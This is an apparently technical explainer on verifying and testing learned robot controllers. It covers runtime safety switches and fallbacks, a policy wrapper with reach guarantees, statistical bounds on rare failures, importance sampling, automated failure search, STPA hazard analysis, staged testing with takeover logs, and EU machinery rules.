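The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. If the analysis divides each variable into 100 values, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. A robot on a floor has two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate, which give 10 billion. Adding the position and velocity of one person gives 10¹⁸. At a billion combinations per second, one pass through them would take about 32 years.

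Many methods track simple shapes, such as boxes, that enclose all the reachable states, instead of listing every combination. But a box usually also contains states the robot cannot reach. If one of these is a collision, the analysis cannot prove that the starting states are recoverable, even if they are. The switch then has to act earlier than necessary.

The monitor can also do the calculation while the robot drives. It then needs to consider only the current state, for example by simulating a full stop from the robot's present position and speed. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance. Calculating during operation makes the switch less cautious but takes more computing power on the robot.

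*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* combines the two approaches. It analyses the controllers in advance and uses the results to quickly build a recoverable set for the current situation. The method kept the vehicle within 1 metre of its path. A proof about a model holds for the physical robot only as far as the two match. In this case the vehicle behaved in ways that the model did not include, so the researchers had to adjust how far ahead the system predicted to add a safety margin.

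### Safe without arriving

The four premises guarantee that the robot does not collide, but not that it reaches its target. A robot that brakes and never moves again meets this guarantee. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design never returns control once it has taken over. They add a way to return control to the learned policy and test it on a ground vehicle that drives to a target among obstacles.

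Allowing the fallback to return control to the learned policy does not prove that the robot will reach its goal, because the robot can keep switching between the two controllers. Under the ASTM practice, an aircraft counts as safe even if it never leaves the fallback.

To prove that the robot will reach its target, the engineer needs a fallback that is sure to get there by itself and a limit on how much the learned policy can interfere with the fallback.

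### The Universal Policy Wrapper

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, from November 2026, meets both conditions. Its wrapper is a switch that uses the critic network from the policy's training. At the start of a run, the wrapper stores the critic's estimate for the starting state. At every later step, it applies three rules:

1. If the robot is in the target region, the fallback drives.
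2. If the critic's estimate is higher than the stored value by at least a set margin, the policy drives and the new estimate replaces the stored one.
3. Otherwise, the policy drives with a probability that shrinks at every step, and the fallback drives the rest of the time.

The main theorem assumes that the critic's estimate has an upper limit, which an engineer can impose by capping the estimate. It also assumes that the fallback reaches the target region from every possible state with some minimum probability, such as 99 per cent. Under these assumptions, the wrapped controller reaches the target region with at least the same probability.

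The proof works because the policy eventually stops driving. If the critic's estimate starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and must rise by at least 0.05 each time the second rule applies, that rule can apply at most 2,000 times. Under the third rule, if the probability starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, the policy drives for at most 1,000 steps on average. Once the policy has stopped for good, the fallback takes the robot to the target from wherever the policy has left it.

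The theorem assumes that the fallback works from every state, which is demanding. A potential field that gets stuck behind a U-shaped wall does not satisfy this assumption, and no fallback does if the policy can damage the robot first. The theorem also gives no limit on the arrival time. With a factor of 0.999, the policy would control the example robot for at least 450 of its 600 steps on average, which might leave the fallback too little time. A second theorem does limit the arrival time, but it also requires the fallback to approach the target at a known rate.

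The researchers tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each setting. In the first, the controller had to bring a pendulum upright, and in the second, it had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. In the third, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while keeping out of a contaminated zone. In the fourth, a robot had to reach a target and could earn extra reward by catching a moving treasure on the way.

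The table shows results for partly trained policies. The wrapper used a cautious setting, in which the fallback supplied 55 to 85 per cent of the commands.

| Task | Policy alone: arrived (%) | Wrapper: arrived (%) | Fallback alone: reward | Wrapper: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 | 100 | −373 | −258 |
| Cart and pole | 90 | 100 | −763 | −464 |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | 100 | −660 | −1,293 |
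| Treasure robot | 3 | 100 | −30 | −8 |

The fallback alone also reached the target in every run, so the wrapper's benefit is the higher reward. The wrapper earned more than the fallback in three of the tasks, but much less with the underwater vehicle, where the unfinished policy did harm before the fallback brought the vehicle to its target. With well-trained policies, the same setting earned more than the fallback alone in all four tasks.

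Settings that gave the policy more control did not always succeed. With a well-trained policy on the pendulum task, the most permissive setting reached the goal in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 77 per cent for the policy alone. This does not contradict the theorem, because each run ended after 200 steps and the theorem sets no time limit.

The wrapper still reached the target in every run when the researchers added random noise to the critic's estimates, with a typical size of up to 200 times the margin in the second rule. They tested this in a version where only the critic could give the policy control. The noise put the fallback in control more often, which lowered the reward in two of the tasks.

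Neither the theorems nor the tests show that the wrapper avoids collisions, as the paper states. An engineer could add a safety filter to prevent them, but would then have to prove again that the robot reaches its goal, because the filter could stall the robot in front of an obstacle while the fallback is in control.

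## Testing for rare failures before the vehicle is used

A proof about the fallback holds only while its assumptions are true, so engineers also have to test the complete robot. But a failure that happens once in thousands of runs may never appear in the tests.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot fails in a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

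(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that makes 2,000 runs a day would fail six times a day. To bring this upper limit down to one failure in 100 million runs, the robot would need about 300 million clean runs. At 12 seconds each, these would take 114 years, or six weeks in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

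A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineer changes the controller to fix that failure, the count of runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

The runs also have to be independent. A deterministic controller in a deterministic simulator does the same thing every time it runs on the same layout, so 1,000 repeats count as one run. If the layouts vary at random, the limit applies only to the kinds of layouts the simulator generates.

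### Testing each class of layout

Most random layouts are easy cases. If an obstacle stands straight ahead in 4 per cent of ordinary runs, an engineer needs about 7,500 random runs to collect 300 such cases. Setting up those 300 directly is much faster, and if all of them succeed, the failure rate in that class is at most about 1 per cent.

To test the dead-ahead class, the engineer places a pillar on the line from the start to the target and then shifts it sideways in small increments. The offsets should include exactly zero, because the band of starting positions that fail can be very narrow. Some runs should add position errors that change sign at every step. To test targets at edges, the engineer puts the target close to a shelf, behind the end of a cabinet and beyond the closed end of a U-shaped wall, and varies the direction of approach.

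Suppose the tests give these failure rates:

| Layout | Share of ordinary runs (%) | Policy alone: failures (%) | With rule module: failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Obstacle dead ahead | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Target at an edge | 1 | 20 | 4 |

To get the overall rate, the engineer multiplies each class's failure rate by its share of ordinary runs and adds the results:

Policy alone: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.59 per cent

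With rule module: 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 ≈ 0.37 per cent

The share of runs assigned to each kind of layout is often a guess, and an error in it changes the estimated overall failure rate. If targets at edges make up 3 per cent of runs instead of 1, and ordinary layouts 93 per cent instead of 95, the policy alone fails in 0.99 per cent of runs. The increase is the 2-point error in the share times the 19.8-point difference between the two failure rates, or 0.02 × 19.8 ≈ 0.4 points.

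Using the wrong share for a class of layout can reverse which controller appears to fail less often. In a building where both rare layouts are ten times rarer, the policy alone fails in 0.24 per cent of runs and the hybrid controller in 0.31 per cent, because the rules' false alarms cause more failures than the rules prevent. This result depends on the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in ordinary layouts, which takes about 40,000 runs of each controller to measure reliably. A test report should therefore give the failure rate for each class of layout, so that the owner of another building can apply different shares.

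### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual runs. The tester presents dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, and then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA poster, use this estimate:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs)

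Here p(x) is the probability of the conditions x in ordinary operation, and q(x) is their probability in the test.

Suppose a thin post blocks the route in one in 500 ordinary runs, but in half of 1,000 test runs. A failure with a post has a weight of (1/500)/(1/2) = 0.004, and a failure without one has a weight of about 2. If 400 runs with a post and one run without a post fail, the estimated failure rate is (400 × 0.004 + 2)/1,000 = 0.36 per cent. The one failure without a post contributes more than the other 400 together, so one more or one fewer such failure would change the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points.

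In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot that failed about once in every 2,800 runs on ordinary terrain. They trained a network to predict which terrain was risky and used it to choose the terrain for about 120,000 runs. At least 681 of these runs failed, compared with about 43 expected on ordinary terrain.

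Large weights can make a small test less informative than its number of trials suggests. In a physical test of a robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials, which gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Their best controller had an estimated failure rate of 3.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 6.6 per cent.

Importance sampling can also cover a whole set of starting states. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines it with a search for critical areas to certify the set's failure probability. An engineer could use such a method to check a recoverable set that is too complicated for a proof.

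The four-legged robot also shows why every change requires a full retest. He and colleagues added a policy trained on risky terrain and a switch that chose between it and the original policy. The failure rate dropped to about 1.5 in 10,000. In matched test runs, the change turned 681 failures into successes but also turned 335 successes into failures. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Henry Liu, the director of the university's Mcity test track, on this "seesaw problem", in which training a system to avoid one failure later leads to others. Repeating only the layouts that failed before would miss the new failures.

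Liu says that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests. An engineer therefore learns far more by recording the smallest clearance in every run than by counting collisions.

### Automated failure search

When nobody knows which conditions are dangerous, a program can search for them. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, which ranks possible paths by a hierarchy of rules. In the simulated scene, a car cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's reading of the car's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but by the 3/n rule its failure rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent.

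Two search methods found collisions in the same scene:

- Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that chooses the position errors. The opponent scores higher when the truck crashes and when the errors are likely ones. The truck crashed in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random errors and keeps the 30 per cent that bring the truck closest to the car. It trains a generative model on these, draws new errors from the model and repeats the process. The truck crashed in 3.1 per cent of 300 runs.

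Neither percentage is the failure rate to expect on the road, because both methods choose errors that cause crashes. The method that produced fewer crashes was arguably more useful, since its crashes were more varied and resulted from errors that were more likely to occur. The opponent in adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern.

An engineer also has to check whether the planner could have avoided each crash. In four of the nine crashes that the diffusion method found, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough. Warner and colleagues classed the other five as planner failures.

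*Triggering the Inevitable* (Girma, April 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses an AI agent to search for failures in hybrid robotic control systems. Girma says these failures can be as rare as one in 10⁸ runs. (The abstract prints "108", presumably because the exponent lost its formatting.) The agent receives the documentation of a simulated environment and a description of the failure, but no access to the internal code. It develops a search method by running its attempts and learning from the results.

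The finished method needed an average of 1.00 runs to trigger the failure across three environments and 15 random seeds, the same as a comparison method with full access to the code. A language model that had a description of the failure but could not test its attempts never triggered a timing-dependent failure on a simulated conveyor belt.

The average of 1.00 does not include the work of developing the method. According to Girma, the method makes up for that work within one seed on the conveyor belt and within five on a task with blocks. The failure to look for was also known in advance. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly reproduce a suspected failure, but little evidence that it can find unsuspected ones. Triggering a failure also does not show how often it happens.

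### From unsafe control actions to tests

A hazard analysis can help an engineer decide which failures to look for. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of component failures. In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues adapt STPA to learned policies, using a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest.

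The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a damaged drone, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The analysis then divides the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, because a neural network has no separate parts to analyse.

For each phase, the analysis covers four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table lists the results for obstacle avoidance, along with a matching test for the example robot's hybrid controller.

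| Type of problem | Unsafe action by the drone | Test for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | Does not avoid an obstacle ahead | Put a pillar dead ahead and check that the policy or the rules steer around it |
| Unneeded action | Avoids an obstacle that is not there | Add lidar noise in an empty corridor and count false takeovers |
| Wrong timing | Starts to avoid the obstacle too late | Move a dummy out from behind a cabinet and measure the distance at takeover |
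| Wrong duration or strength | Avoids the obstacle too weakly | Delay the brakes, force an early handback and measure the smallest clearance |

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested the drone with the target directly behind a tree, the dead-ahead layout. With a cluster of three trees in still air, the drone's success rate fell to 90 per cent, and it passed too close to the trees several times. They attribute this to weak avoidance. With a single tree and a wind of 9 metres per second, the drone steered too weakly in some runs and too strongly in others. The method also requires tests with sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings and slow motors.

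Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence for that limit is weak, because one failure in 20 runs at that wind speed is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The researchers retrained the drone with wind and a clearance penalty but did not report how it then performed.

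The method relies on people to choose the phases, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find every failure. Its main benefit is that it makes engineers consider unneeded and badly timed actions as well as missing ones.

### From simulation to supervised operation

Tests usually start in simulation and add real hardware in stages. Each stage can reveal problems that did not appear in the previous one, such as brakes that respond later than the simulated ones.

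| Stage | What is real | Extra data to log |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Control software | Smallest clearance in each run |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and the robot's own computer, with simulated sensor readings | Longest delay between a reading and the command |
| Closed course | The whole robot, among dummies and movable obstacles | Measured stopping distances and lidar errors |
| Supervised operation | The robot in its workplace, with a person ready to take over | Sensor data from before each human takeover, and how often each layout occurs |

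At every stage, the engineer should also log the same four events, so that the results are comparable:

- **Takeovers**, with the trigger, the robot's speed and the distance to the obstacle. Takeovers by a person need a separate count.
- **Failed handbacks**, for example when the robot collides or the rule module has to take over again within 5 seconds.
- **Stalls**, for example when the robot gains less than 0.1 metres in 3 seconds without a planned reason to wait.
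- **Collisions**, with a record of whether the policy or the rule module was driving and how long ago control last changed.

The last item would have exposed the main weakness of the drone that Hatch and colleagues flew between parked cars. The drone hit cars mostly during the fallback or just after it.

Tests should report handbacks to the learned policy separately for each type of road layout. *CRRL* (2026), which adds a recovery module to a PPO driving policy, reports the number of recoveries per run, their average length and the share that succeeded. The success rate ranged from about 6 to 63 per cent across three road layouts, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

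Stalls matter because the rule module can cause them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searched for failures in four-legged robots that had to follow a commanded velocity. In the failures it found, the robots came close to boxes and their obstacle avoidance stopped them. These failures would not have appeared in a log that recorded only collisions.

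Stalls can also give an early warning. In *CARE*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) delayed the simulated person's reaction to the robot by up to 2 seconds. The share of runs in which the robot stalled or lost track of the person changed more than the success rate did. Their physical run only demonstrated that the controller works on a real robot, and one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

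Physical runs are expensive, but a small number of them can correct the failure rate estimated from a large simulated test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method. Suppose the example robot fails in 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated layouts. The engineer picks 200 of the layouts at random and rebuilds them on a closed course. If the robot fails on 5 per cent of these 200 layouts in the physical runs and 3 per cent in simulation, the corrected estimate is 2 + (5 − 3) = 4 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 physical runs, so more simulation would barely reduce it.

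*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combined a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving with a rule-based fallback. The fallback cut collisions by 95 per cent compared with the learned planner alone, and the hybrid controller drove a real car on public roads in downtown San Francisco.

### A wheelchair on city pavements

*ChairNav* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many times the user took over from a learned policy as it drove an electric wheelchair along 1.61 kilometres of public pavement. The user could take control with the joystick at any moment. The wheelchair had no rule-based fallback, so the user filled that role.

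The user took over 55 times with an early version of the policy, or about once every 29 metres. Huang and colleagues then trained the policy further on 29 minutes of driving from earlier takeovers. With the new version, the user took over 28 times, or about once every 57 metres. The final system drove itself 93.4 per cent of the time.

If takeovers are independent, chance alone could not plausibly explain a drop this large. But each version drove the route only once, and a quieter pavement on the day of the later run could explain part of the drop. The wheelchair is also still far from ready to drive without supervision. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it needs less than one takeover every 10 kilometres, it would have to drive 30 kilometres without any.

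Some takeovers happened for reasons other than a near-collision. A user might want to keep further from the kerb, for example, or the wheelchair might not follow the policy's path accurately. Huang and colleagues added a correction for tracking errors to reduce takeovers caused by inaccurate path following. A safety log should therefore record the reason for each takeover, and the engineer can replay the situation in a simulator to check whether a collision would have followed.

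A takeover begins some time after the mistake that caused it, because people and machines take time to react. In one example, Huang and colleagues used the user's correction to retrain the policy's response to a camera image from 2.6 seconds earlier. A log that began when the user touched the joystick would not have included the original mistake.

### Rules and standards for mobile robots

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) still governs the safety of new mobile robots in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace it on 20 January 2027. Separate aviation rules cover drones.

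The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in a protected enclosure or to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. Machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data about their software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year.

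An independent body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" if they perform a safety function. This term can be interpreted to include or exclude a network that no longer changes after training. A manufacturer can avoid the question by using fixed rules for the safety functions and the learned policy only for steering.

International standards add technical detail. They are voluntary, but manufacturers often use them to show that a machine meets the law. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. For robots in places open to the public, it refers to ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

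ISO 3691-4 requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d, which under ISO 13849-1 means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, proving this through driving alone would take 3 million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Manufacturers instead calculate the level from the reliability of the components, the use of duplicate channels and the system's ability to detect its own faults.
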